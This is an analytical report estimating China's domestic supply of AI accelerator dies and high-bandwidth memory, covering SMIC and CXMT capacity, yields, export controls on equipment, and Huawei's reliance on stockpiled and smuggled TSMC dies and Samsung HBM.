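Some of these numbers are compatible. The 85,000 covers only lithography, and it includes 14-nanometre wafers, which need fewer exposures. Morgan Stanley's 7,000 excludes phone chips. But Nikkei's figure does conflict with the two forecasts for 2025. Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and output, since a factory can have most of its machines in place and still process few wafers. In February 2026 SMIC warned that equipment it had already bought might not become full production capacity that year, according to Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*. The lower figure also fits better with the queue for wafers that *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described in July.

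Nikkei's sources also said that China wanted to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years. That is ambitious compared with SMIC's overall expansion. Across all kinds of chips, the company added about 50,000 wafers a month of 300-millimetre capacity in 2025 and planned about 40,000 more for 2026. If SMIC alone had to supply the extra 80,000 advanced wafers a month, they would take up all of its expansion for two years at the 2026 rate. SMIC would also need more machines per wafer than it does for simpler chips.

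SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Ahmad and Wagner say the government directed it to do so. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts several thousand wafers a month from Hua Hong by the end of 2026. Those wafers would be a larger share of the national total if that total is 20,000 rather than 60,000.

### Huawei's factories and the imported machines

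Huawei is also equipping its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that the factories they believe Huawei owns could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

That now looks too optimistic for advanced chips. In February 2026, Nikkei described one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot production. Another, Dongguan Guangmao, was still aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nanometres. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry.

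Huawei-linked factories may have helped more by acquiring machines. Industry sources told CSIS that a shortage of etching, deposition and inspection equipment, not lithography, limited the growth of SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity, according to an account on SemiWiki, an industry forum. Multi-patterning needs a lot of all three types of equipment. SMIC had acquired its DUV lithography machines before Dutch controls took effect in 2023.

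US rules barred sales of some of this equipment for making advanced chips but allowed them for older ones. According to CSIS, as reported by Wccftech, two companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought the machines legally by telling American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometres. CSIS also says that Huawei's factory in Dongguan obtained the types of equipment SMIC needed, and that SMIC, with the help of such machines, was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of 2025. Jefferies also found that China had moved equipment to the companies best able to use it, China Daily (2025) reported.

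Moving machines between factories can raise advanced output quickly, but only for a time. After that, growth depends on new imports or Chinese-made replacements. Huawei has set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and Patel and colleagues say it recently raised $2.8 billion. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist quoted in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), still considers advanced manufacturing a key area in which China lags.

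Installed machines also need spare parts, software and maintenance. Since October 2022, American engineers have needed a licence to service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Parts are easier to get. Patel and colleagues point out that a Swiss supplier such as VAT Group, which makes vacuum components, can keep shipping even if Washington restricts its American competitors. A broad cut-off of parts and servicing would threaten SMIC's existing wafer production, whereas a ban on new machines only limits growth.

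### Phones compete for the same wafers

SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors and accelerators on the same advanced production lines. At the yields in the die-size table, one 910C uses as much wafer capacity as 46 phone chips. An Ascend 950 uses as much as 13 because its dies are smaller, which makes accelerators a much better use of a wafer than before.

Epoch AI says Huawei ships tens of millions of phones a year. If 40 million of them needed a chip like the Kirin 9020, making those chips would take about 10,000 wafers a month. Moving half of those wafers to the Ascend 950 would provide three million good dies a year, enough for 1.5 million accelerators. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that many in 2026.

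Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for Huawei to make so many phone chips. Other Chinese phone brands, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still use processors made by TSMC, so China would not run out of phones if Huawei made fewer. But Huawei would lose profitable phone sales, and it would gain nothing from extra Ascend dies without memory to go with them. Its phones may also start to need more silicon, because its 2026 phone chip stacks part of its logic in two layers.

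### Can 20,000 wafers make millions of dies a month?

Patel and colleagues write that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". This is impossible for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers at 78 dies each hold 1.56 million dies, fewer than two million even at perfect yield. SMIC would get about 620,000 good dies a month at a 40% yield and about 280,000 at 18%.

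The Ascend 950's smaller dies come closer. At a 35% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would give about a million good dies. Two million would require a 70% yield, and therefore a defect density about a third of the one in Epoch AI's example.

The claim makes sense if "month" should read "year". At yields between 18% and 40%, 20,000 wafers a month would produce 3.3 million to 7.5 million 910C dies a year. A yearly figure also fits the same study's forecast that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory. That would take a little over ten million dies, or around 850,000 a month.

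The correction doesn't change the study's main conclusion that SMIC would not be the bottleneck for Ascend production. Even 3.3 million dies would be enough for 1.65 million 910Cs a year, while Patel and colleagues expected domestic memory to support no more than 300,000 in 2026.

Memory is probably scarcer than dies for Huawei, even at Nikkei's lower figure of 20,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At 50 good dies per wafer, these need about 3,600 wafers a month, or 4,800 if a quarter of the packages fail, which is at most a quarter of Nikkei's figure. Smaller designers have less claim on SMIC's capacity and may well run short of wafers first. Dies could also become a limit for Huawei if it relies more on slower memory, which is easier to get.

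### How elastic is the supply of dies?

Over a few months, the supply of new dies barely responds to price. SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to James, so running at full capacity would have added less than 7%. A wafer also takes months to pass through an advanced factory. SMIC can't gain much by turning away foreign customers, because China already accounted for 90.8% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). In the short term, SMIC has responded to strong demand partly by raising wafer prices.

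Over one to three years, the supply of accelerator dies could be quite elastic, mainly because Huawei could move wafers from phone chips to accelerators. If accelerators use 3,600 wafers a month and phones use 10,000, moving a tenth of the phone wafers would raise the supply of accelerator dies by 28%. If a 20% rise in accelerator prices led Huawei to do this, the elasticity would be 1.4, though the size of Huawei's response is a guess.

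Much of the growth that forecasters expect over this period would come from higher yield, which SMIC's engineers would be trying to raise almost regardless of price. Morgan Stanley forecasts that wafers for AI chips will rise from 7,000 a month in 2025 to 18,000 in 2027, and that yield will rise from 30% to 70%. The output of good dies would then grow sixfold, with the extra wafers contributing a factor of 2.6 and the higher yield a factor of 2.3.

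The next Ascend generation could use up some of the gain. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 960 to double the performance of the 950 on the same N+3 process, which would require much more silicon per unit. Huawei has brought the first version of the 960 forward to early 2027.

Beyond three years, the elasticity depends mostly on access to machines. Nikkei's sources mention a target of another 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. AnySilicon puts SMIC's total capacity in mid-2026 at 1.097 million 200-millimetre wafers a month, equal in area to about 490,000 of the 300-millimetre wafers used for advanced chips. To meet the target, China would have to add roughly that much capacity again in about four years, all of it for the most difficult processes.

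If China can keep importing DUV, etching and inspection machines, high prices and subsidies can pay for many more wafers, and the elasticity could stay above one. If imports and servicing stop, output can grow only as fast as Chinese toolmakers improve and SMIC's yields rise. Even without more wafers, cutting the defect density from 0.26 to 0.14 per square centimetre would raise the number of good Ascend 950 dies on each wafer from 50 to about 82.

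## How much high-bandwidth memory can China make?

In Epoch AI's model, CXMT makes about 90% of China's domestic HBM. It is the world's fourth-largest producer of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. In the SemiAnalysis study *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expect CXMT to have capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, including nearly 30,000 for HBM. Most of the memory on those HBM wafers will never reach an accelerator, because so many dies and stacks fail.

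### From memory wafer to finished stack

HBM starts as DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. Turning it into HBM takes seven steps:

1. The factory prints memory dies on a wafer. HBM dies are larger than ordinary ones and have to perform better, so a smaller share of them work.
2. An etching machine drills narrow holes into each die, and deposition machines line the holes and fill them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry data and power up and down the stack. They are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 deep, according to Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*
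3. The factory tests the dies and records which ones work.
4. A machine grinds the back of the wafer until it is about 50 micrometres thick, with the wafer glued to a carrier so that it doesn't break.
5. A saw separates the dies, and another machine stacks eight or twelve good ones on a base die, which routes signals between the stack and the processor.
6. The maker bonds the layers together.
7. It tests the finished stack.

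The bonding method affects yield and how well the stack sheds heat. Samsung and Micron press and heat the dies one at a time, with a film between them. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with an epoxy compound, which is faster and carries heat away better. Zakaria writes that CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method, although Wang and colleagues consider this unsettled. Thin dies warp more easily under this method, and each maker needs an epoxy suited to its own process. SK Hynix spent years developing its compound with the Japanese supplier NAMICS under an exclusive deal. CXMT will probably have to do similar work with a Chinese supplier.

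### Eight layers and twelve

One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer survives assembly with probability p, and failures are independent, the share of stacks that work is:

Y = pⁿ

where n is the number of layers. Wang and colleagues assume that 70% of CXMT's eight-layer stacks survive assembly, which implies a success rate of 95.6% per layer. The table shows how that rate, and two better ones, affect taller stacks.

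| Success rate per layer | 8-layer stacks that work | 12-layer stacks that work |
|---|---|---|
| 95.6% | 70% | 59% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% |

A taller stack also uses more dies. At a 95.6% yield per layer, a thousand good dies make about 88 working eight-layer stacks but only 49 twelve-layer stacks. Each twelve-layer stack holds 50% more memory, so total memory falls by just 16%. The real loss is probably larger, because heat and warping get worse as stacks get taller.

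This calculation can count only assembly losses because the factory tests the dies before stacking them. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35% of the dies on CXMT's HBM3 wafers work. If the company stacked eight untested dies, all eight would work about once in 4,400 attempts.

Huawei can avoid some of the difficulty by using shorter stacks. It lists the Ascend 950DT with either 144 or 96 gigabytes of memory, both at 4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version uses four eight-layer stacks instead of four twelve-layer ones, which suits what CXMT can make. From the same number of good dies, CXMT can supply memory for about 80% more 96-gigabyte chips than 144-gigabyte ones.

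### CXMT's path to HBM3E

The recent generations of HBM are HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. In late 2025, Zakaria placed CXMT at HBM2, more than two generations behind SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

CXMT's ordinary memory was closer to the leaders. TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* describes a retail memory module with dies made on CXMT's G4 process, which was about three years behind the three largest makers. G4 corresponds to the 1z generation, which Zakaria considers good enough for HBM up to HBM3.

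Chinese makers had sent out HBM3 samples, but Mujtaba reports in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT's project slipped to the second half of 2026. One reported difficulty was a newer transistor design, the high-κ metal gate, which makes the circuits around the memory cells faster and reduces leakage. Chipmakers already use it in processors, but the heat needed to make it can damage memory cells on the same wafer. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to produce a stable supply of eight-layer HBM3 and might skip HBM3 to concentrate on HBM3E.

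At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was producing HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production, a trial stage in which specifications can still change. The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* said that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing the memory and that CXMT planned to expand production in 2027.

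On 28 October Reuters published the first yield figures. Two people familiar with the matter put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and one of them expected limited production within two months. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT had sent customers two versions, a standard design and an update meant to improve yield, according to *China's CXMT will make AI memory despite yields as low as 20%* (Popa, 2026).

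Production seems to have started on schedule. Morgan Stanley wrote on 5 December that CXMT had begun mass production in November with a yield of about 40%. Two days earlier, Nomura had estimated a yield of about 25%. Both figures come from a Korean newspaper article that cites Chinese and other foreign media (장, 2026, *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*).

| Estimate | Product | Yield | What it counts |
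|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | HBM3, 8 layers | about 25% | 35% of dies × 70% of stacks |
| Reuters' sources, October 2026 | HBM3E | 20% to 30% | unspecified |
| Nomura, 3 December 2026 | HBM3E | about 25% | after final testing |
| Morgan Stanley, 5 December 2026 | HBM3E | about 40% | unspecified |

The banks may disagree less than they seem to. If 40% of CXMT's dies work and 70% of its stacks survive assembly, the yield after final testing is 28%, close to Nomura's figure. Even 25% would be slightly better than Wang and colleagues expected, because they thought twelve-layer HBM3E would have lower yields than eight-layer HBM3.

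Some people in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach yields of 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. According to reports that 장 cites, Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of 10% to 20% when they began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, and the industry now estimates them at around 70%. At a similar pace, CXMT would not reach 70% until about 2028.

CXMT's record with DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM, is hard to use as a guide because outside estimates of its yield also conflicted. TrendForce relayed reports that the yield had risen from 50% to 80%, with a target of about 90% by the end of 2025. But Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025* put it just above 50% that summer.

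### XMC, YMTC and Huawei's own brand

Epoch AI assumes that XMC, the other domestic supplier in its model, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. XMC would have to make several times more than that to change the national total much. Epoch AI also expects two smaller DRAM makers, JHICC and Swaysure, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. Some estimates put China's total DRAM capacity, for all uses, at 1.4 million wafers a month by then.

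YMTC makes flash memory and is not included in Epoch AI's HBM estimates. But it already mass-produces flash with hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads of two pieces of silicon without solder. Today's HBM uses tiny solder bumps, but the industry may need hybrid bonding for taller stacks. YMTC could therefore help with stacking even if another company made the DRAM.

Huawei sells the memory in the 950DT under its own brand, HiZQ 2.0, and has not named the manufacturer. CXMT is the obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues expect it to work with Huawei to produce custom HBM that doesn't follow the industry standard, and Epoch AI assumes that CXMT and XMC supply most of the 950DT's memory in 2026. The Huawei brand is therefore weak evidence that China has another HBM supplier.

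### About three accelerators per wafer

The table estimates how many Ascend 950DTs CXMT's wafers can support by following one wafer through to finished accelerators. The die and stack yields come from Wang and colleagues. The four stacks per unit and the packaging yield come from Epoch AI, which applied that packaging yield to older Ascends. The 500 dies per wafer is an assumption for a die of about 125 square millimetres.

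| Step | Assumption | Result per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory dies | 500 per wafer | 500 |
| Working dies | 35% | 175 |
| Stacks started | 8 dies each | 21.9 |
| Working stacks | 70% | 15.3 |
| Sets of memory for a 950DT | 4 stacks each | 3.8 |
| Finished 950DTs | 80% survive packaging | 3.1 |

By comparison, one SMIC wafer holds enough good dies for about 25 Ascend 950s. Huawei therefore needs between six and seven CXMT wafers for each SMIC wafer it turns into 950DTs, so memory can limit its output even though SMIC's advanced wafers are much scarcer than CXMT's.

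Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and that this will rise to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI treats these figures as year-end rates. It assumes a five-month lag between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator, so accelerators finished in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026.

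Suppose CXMT started 5,000 wafers a month from August to December 2025, or 25,000 in all. If the rate then rose steadily towards 30,000 a month, it averaged about 12,300 from January to July 2026, which adds 86,000 wafers and brings the total for 2026 to 111,000. The table extends this calculation to the next two years, first with the current yield and then with an overall yield of 50%.

| Units finished in | Wafers started in time | 950DTs at 25% yield | 950DTs at 50% yield |
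|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 111,000 | 340,000 | – |
| 2027 | 385,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
| 2028 | 726,000 | 2.2 million | 4.5 million |

With the 75% share it has in Epoch AI's model, Huawei would have enough memory for 255,000 units in 2026. Epoch AI's own estimate, which includes XMC's contribution, is about 240,000. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the 255,000 figure relies on a guessed die count and leaves out the small number of wafers CXMT needs for base dies.

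Timing makes a large difference while production is growing this quickly. Multiplying the year-end monthly rate of 30,000 by twelve and ignoring the lag would give 1.1 million units for 2026, more than three times as many.

The figures for 2027 and 2028 are for 950DTs with 96 gigabytes of memory each. Later Ascend chips will probably need more memory, so the same number of wafers will supply fewer chips. If each chip used eight of these stacks, the number of chips would be halved.

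Assembly capacity could also fall behind. 장 writes that CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year. If CXMT processes wafers before it has the capacity to stack them, the accelerators that use that memory will arrive later than the table assumes.

### The income that CXMT gives up

Every wafer CXMT uses for HBM is one it can't use for ordinary DRAM, which a shortage has made extremely profitable. According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT's average selling price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters, so by early 2026 it had more than quadrupled. The company's operating margin reached 70%. They judge that CXMT earns much higher margins on ordinary DRAM than on HBM, and that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM.

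Their other estimates imply roughly how much revenue CXMT gives up on each wafer it uses for HBM. They expect revenue of more than $50 billion in 2026, almost all of it from ordinary DRAM. Capacity grows from about 265,000 to 350,000 wafers a month over the year, so CXMT processes about 3.7 million wafers and earns around $13,500 from each. At current yields, an HBM wafer provides 15.3 stacks of 24 gigabytes, or about 370 gigabytes in total. CXMT would have to sell that memory for $37 a gigabyte to earn the same revenue, before counting the extra cost of stacking.

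Epoch AI uses $15 a gigabyte as a very conservative price for smuggled HBM. At that price, an HBM wafer would bring in about $5,500, which is $8,000 less than a wafer of ordinary memory. If CXMT made 30,000 HBM wafers a month, it would lose $2.9 billion a year in income, about 6% of its expected revenue.

Huawei could afford to cover the difference. Paying $37 a gigabyte instead of $15 would add about $2,600 to the cost of each finished 950DT, allowing for packaging losses, and Epoch AI guesses the chip will sell for around $20,000. Better yields would shrink the gap. At an overall yield of 50%, CXMT would break even at $18 a gigabyte.

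These calculations suggest that a small price rise may not change how many wafers CXMT allocates to HBM. If the price rose 20%, from $15 to $18 a gigabyte, a company that cared only about profit would still prefer to make ordinary memory, so the elasticity would be near zero. Close to the break-even price, though, the response could be large. Moving 1% of CXMT's 350,000 wafers to HBM would raise the supply of HBM wafers by 12%, provided the company had the drilling and stacking equipment to process them.

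A fall in the price of ordinary memory would have the same effect as a rise in the price of HBM, but it doesn't look likely soon. Wang and colleagues expect the DRAM shortage to worsen in 2027 and possibly last through 2028. CXMT also can't quickly build enough capacity to serve both markets. In the first quarter of 2026 it shipped 11% more bits while its price rose 57%. That implies a supply elasticity of at most 0.2, because some of the growth would have happened without the price rise.

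Government pressure may affect how much HBM CXMT makes more than price does. State funds will own well over 30% of the company after its stock-market listing, and Wang and colleagues account for government pressure in forecasting that HBM's share of CXMT's wafers will rise from 2% at the end of 2025 to 20% at the end of 2028. CXMT's spending plans show less sign of such a shift. Its listing prospectus allocates 29.5 billion yuan to production lines, newer DRAM processes and research but does not mention HBM. CXMT may be avoiding mention of a product that Washington has tried to block, so the omission doesn't rule out a large expansion.

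### Which tools can CXMT still buy?

Export controls mainly restrict the production of memory dies, but CXMT and its assembly partners can still import most of the equipment that turns dies into stacks. The table draws on accounts by Epoch AI and Zakaria.

| Step | Do export controls cover the tools? |
|---|---|
| Printing the finest layers with EUV | Yes |
| Etching the capacitor holes | Yes, for advanced tools |
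| Drilling the vertical connections | Partly; they cover Lam Research of the US but not Tokyo Electron |
| Filling the connections with metal | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | Only to a limited extent |
| Cutting out the dies | No |
| Bonding the stack | No |

Chinese toolmakers can fill some of the gaps. AMEC, based in Shanghai, advertises a machine that drills vertical connections as narrow as 1 micrometre, finer than HBM needs. Naura, in Beijing, sells a competing machine. Both companies also offer tools for etching the capacitor holes, which are 40 to 60 times as deep as they are wide. Zakaria concludes that neither etching nor deposition will hold China back much, although he warns that the toolmakers may exaggerate their specifications.

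His figures make this less certain than it sounds. He puts China's self-sufficiency at about 15% for advanced etching and 5% to 10% for deposition. Chinese companies can evidently build these machines, but they would have to build many more for China to produce 100,000 HBM wafers a month without imported equipment. In the meantime, CXMT depends on its existing machines and on suppliers such as Tokyo Electron. If Japan adopted the US restrictions in full, a shortage of etching and deposition machines could limit CXMT's growth before lithography does.

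Bonding machines are much easier to get. Besi, a leading maker of hybrid bonders, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. The figures cover more than memory, but they show that Chinese firms are stocking up on assembly equipment while they can. CXMT's stacking problems are therefore more likely to come from inexperience, which is easier to fix, than from a lack of machines.

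### Will China get stuck at HBM4?

Zakaria expects China to fall behind again at HBM4 and to have serious trouble with HBM4E, the generation after it. One reason is lithography. DRAM makers name their recent generations 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ, from coarsest to finest, and most of CXMT's production is at the 1z level. Micron reached 1β using only DUV machines and multi-patterning, so CXMT could probably do the same. Micron began using EUV for one layer at 1γ, and Zakaria thinks CXMT would get stuck there without EUV.

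The other reason is the base die. Makers have mostly used memory processes for it, but HBM4 needs faster signals, so SK Hynix and Samsung have switched to the processes used to make processors. The best of these base dies use 5-nanometre technology or finer, which SMIC would struggle to supply. CXMT could settle for a 12-nanometre base die or, as Micron did for HBM4, stay with a memory process. Zakaria estimates that the memory process would reduce bandwidth by about 10%.

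The lithography argument may overstate the barrier. Zakaria cites an estimate that EUV adds about 3% to 5% to yield at advanced generations and removes 20% to 30% of the process steps. A state-backed company selling into a shortage could do without those benefits. But CXMT may lose more than Micron would, because it already has lower yields and less experience with the finest patterns.

CXMT went from HBM2 to HBM3E in about a year, and it doubled its share of world DRAM revenue to 10% in the year to mid-2026. Kuai Keji, a Chinese technology site that 장 quotes, puts domestic HBM3E about two years behind but argues that the hardest part was making it at all, and that Chinese companies excel at expanding capacity. But 고 (2026), in *중CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차*, finds that CXMT's progress in ordinary DRAM has not narrowed the gap in HBM. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are already mass-producing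 HBM4, while CXMT's HBM3E performs more like HBM3.

The optimists are probably right about volume until about 2028, because CXMT can make many more stacks by improving its HBM3E yields and using more of its wafers for HBM, neither of which requires EUV. A limit at HBM4 would matter more for later accelerators. Huawei plans 14.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the Ascend 970 in late 2028, and Epoch AI infers that Huawei is counting on memory between HBM3E and HBM4.

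If that memory isn't ready, Huawei could use more stacks of the older HBM3E. The fastest standard version moves about 1.2 terabytes per second per stack, according to Tom's Hardware, so an Ascend 970 would need twelve stacks. At current yields, each CXMT wafer would then provide enough memory for one finished accelerator instead of three.

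## How much output rests on stockpiled and smuggled parts?

Huawei made about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected it to make 805,000 in 2025. CXMT was producing very little HBM at the time and SMIC was still struggling with large dies, so Huawei relied on about 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC and probably most of the 13 million foreign HBM stacks that Chinese companies had bought by the end of 2024.

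### Nearly three million dies

In autumn 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. Reuters' sources said the die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

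SemiAnalysis treats the link between Huawei and Sophgo as established. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. That comes to roughly $170 a die, or $345 for the two dies in a 910C.

Making the same 2.9 million dies in China would have taken SMIC about 13 to 30 months at Morgan Stanley's figure of 7,000 AI wafers a month for 2025. It would have needed about 93,000 wafers at a 40% yield, or about 207,000 at 18%.

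The TSMC dies may have been enough for every Ascend of 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 653,000 910Cs, with two dies each, in the 2025 total. If the other 152,000 units were 910Bs, with one die each, the year's output contained 1.46 million dies. The 2024 output was mostly 910Bs and contained between 0.5 and 0.76 million. If a fifth of packages failed, Huawei used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies over the two years, slightly fewer than it had from TSMC. The output of those years is therefore not evidence that SMIC could make Ascend dies in volume. Huawei may still have used SMIC dies, and Patel and colleagues include some in their count.

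US authorities closed this route quickly but have been slow to punish anyone for it. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips of 7 nanometres or finer that could be used for AI. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei.

In April 2025 Reuters' sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. Patel and colleagues wrote that month that TSMC "is being fined" $1 billion, but Claims Journal recorded no public action against the company, which said it was cooperating with the investigation. TSMC had still received no such fine by February 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), called that settlement its second-highest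 penalty ever. The settlement would have ranked third if TSMC had been fined $1 billion, because the bureau had also fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023.

### What TechInsights found in the 910C

TechInsights found processor dies from TSMC and an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples of Huawei's 910C. It announced on 25 August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses of a 910C (TechInsights, 2025), and the results became public that October in Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

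According to Bloomberg, TSMC said that the dies matched those TechInsights analysed in October 2024 and that it no longer made them. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, and Samsung says it complies with export rules. All three statements fit the teardown if Huawei was using up old stock it had obtained from other buyers.

A teardown shows who made the parts in a few units but not how common those parts are. By April 2025 the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, and Patel and colleagues say that every one contained TSMC dies. If a quarter of all Ascends had used SMIC dies, there would be only about a 6% chance that ten units picked at random all had TSMC dies. But the units that reached laboratories weren't a random sample and may have come from early batches.

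Huawei may depend on TSMC for more than accelerators. Patel and colleagues believe that intermediaries also obtained TSMC-made chips for Huawei's network switches and data-centre processors, some of them at 5 nanometres, and that Huawei was stockpiling the networking equipment. This allegation conflicts with TSMC's statement that it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. If the allegation is true, losing access to TSMC's chips would force Huawei to make them at SMIC too, using wafers that could otherwise go to Ascend accelerators.

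### Thirteen million memory stacks

Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million HBM stacks in the stockpile, according to Patel and colleagues. It had failed to win a place in Western accelerators and had memory to sell. The press had reported for months that the HBM controls of December 2024 were coming. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, more than half the stockpile, to China in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Patel and colleagues say Chinese customers bought the memory and passed it on to Huawei.

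Epoch AI assumes that each stack in the stockpile holds 16 gigabytes, for a total of 208 million gigabytes. At its current yields, CXMT gets about 370 gigabytes of working HBM from a wafer, so it would need around 560,000 wafers to replace the stockpile. That is almost 19 months of production at the 30,000 wafers a month that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach at the end of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates how many stockpiled memory stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026 by subtracting the number it had already used. Each 910B chip takes four stacks and each 910C takes eight. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work and that the memory in failed packages is lost, so it divides the number of stacks in finished chips by 0.8 to get the total used.

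| Step | Calculation | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign stacks in China | – | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 80% of 13.0 million | 10.4 million |
| Used in 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 | 1.5 million |
| Used in 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough to start 350,000 more 910Cs and finish 280,000.

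This estimate is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so modest changes in the assumptions change it a lot. Huawei could finish only 150,000 more 910Cs if it got 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, and 410,000 more if it got 90%. With the 75% packaging yield that CSIS's sources reported for the 910C, the estimate is about 215,000.

Epoch AI also subtracts only the memory used in late 2024 and in 2025. If all 507,000 Ascends from 2024 were 910Bs that drew on the same 13 million stacks, and 2025 output matched what Patel and colleagues expected, Huawei would have used 9.8 million stacks by the end of 2025. That would leave enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. This may be why Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the stock lasts into 2026.

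Huawei estimated that its HBM would last for a year of production, according to CSIS's sources, as relayed by TrendForce. A year's production at the 2025 rate and mix of chips takes about 7.3 million stacks. Huawei must therefore have held fewer stacks than Epoch AI's figure of 10.4 million when it made the estimate, or have planned to make more accelerators than it did.

Huawei can't use the leftover memory in its newer chips. The stacks are mostly HBM2E, two generations behind HBM3E, and hold 16 gigabytes each. The Ascend 950DT needs faster stacks of at least 24 gigabytes. Epoch AI therefore assigns all the leftover memory to the 910C, which means Huawei also has to find more of the large 665 mm² dies.

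Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, after adjusting for smuggled memory. If a fifth of packages fail, that will take almost 1.1 million dies. Huawei used at least 2.5 million in 2024 and 2025, so the three-year total would be at least 3.5 million, about 600,000 more than TSMC supplied. The 2026 estimate can be right only if SMIC has made the remaining dies.

### Smuggled memory

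The public allegations centre on CoAsia, the only distributor of Samsung's HBM in Greater China, and Faraday, a chip-design services firm. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that CoAsia's revenue had risen sharply just after the HBM controls took effect, and alleged that the two companies were supplying restricted memory to China. They said some of this trade may have been technically legal. In September they reported that both companies' revenue had returned to normal, and said they believed this particular trade had stopped because they had exposed it.

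Epoch AI uses the same revenue filings to estimate quantities. It treats revenue above each company's earlier level as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. It estimates that this was enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and will be enough for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the 2025 smuggled memory let Huawei save an equal amount of its stockpile for 2026, which raises the number of additional 910Cs from 280,000 to 430,000.

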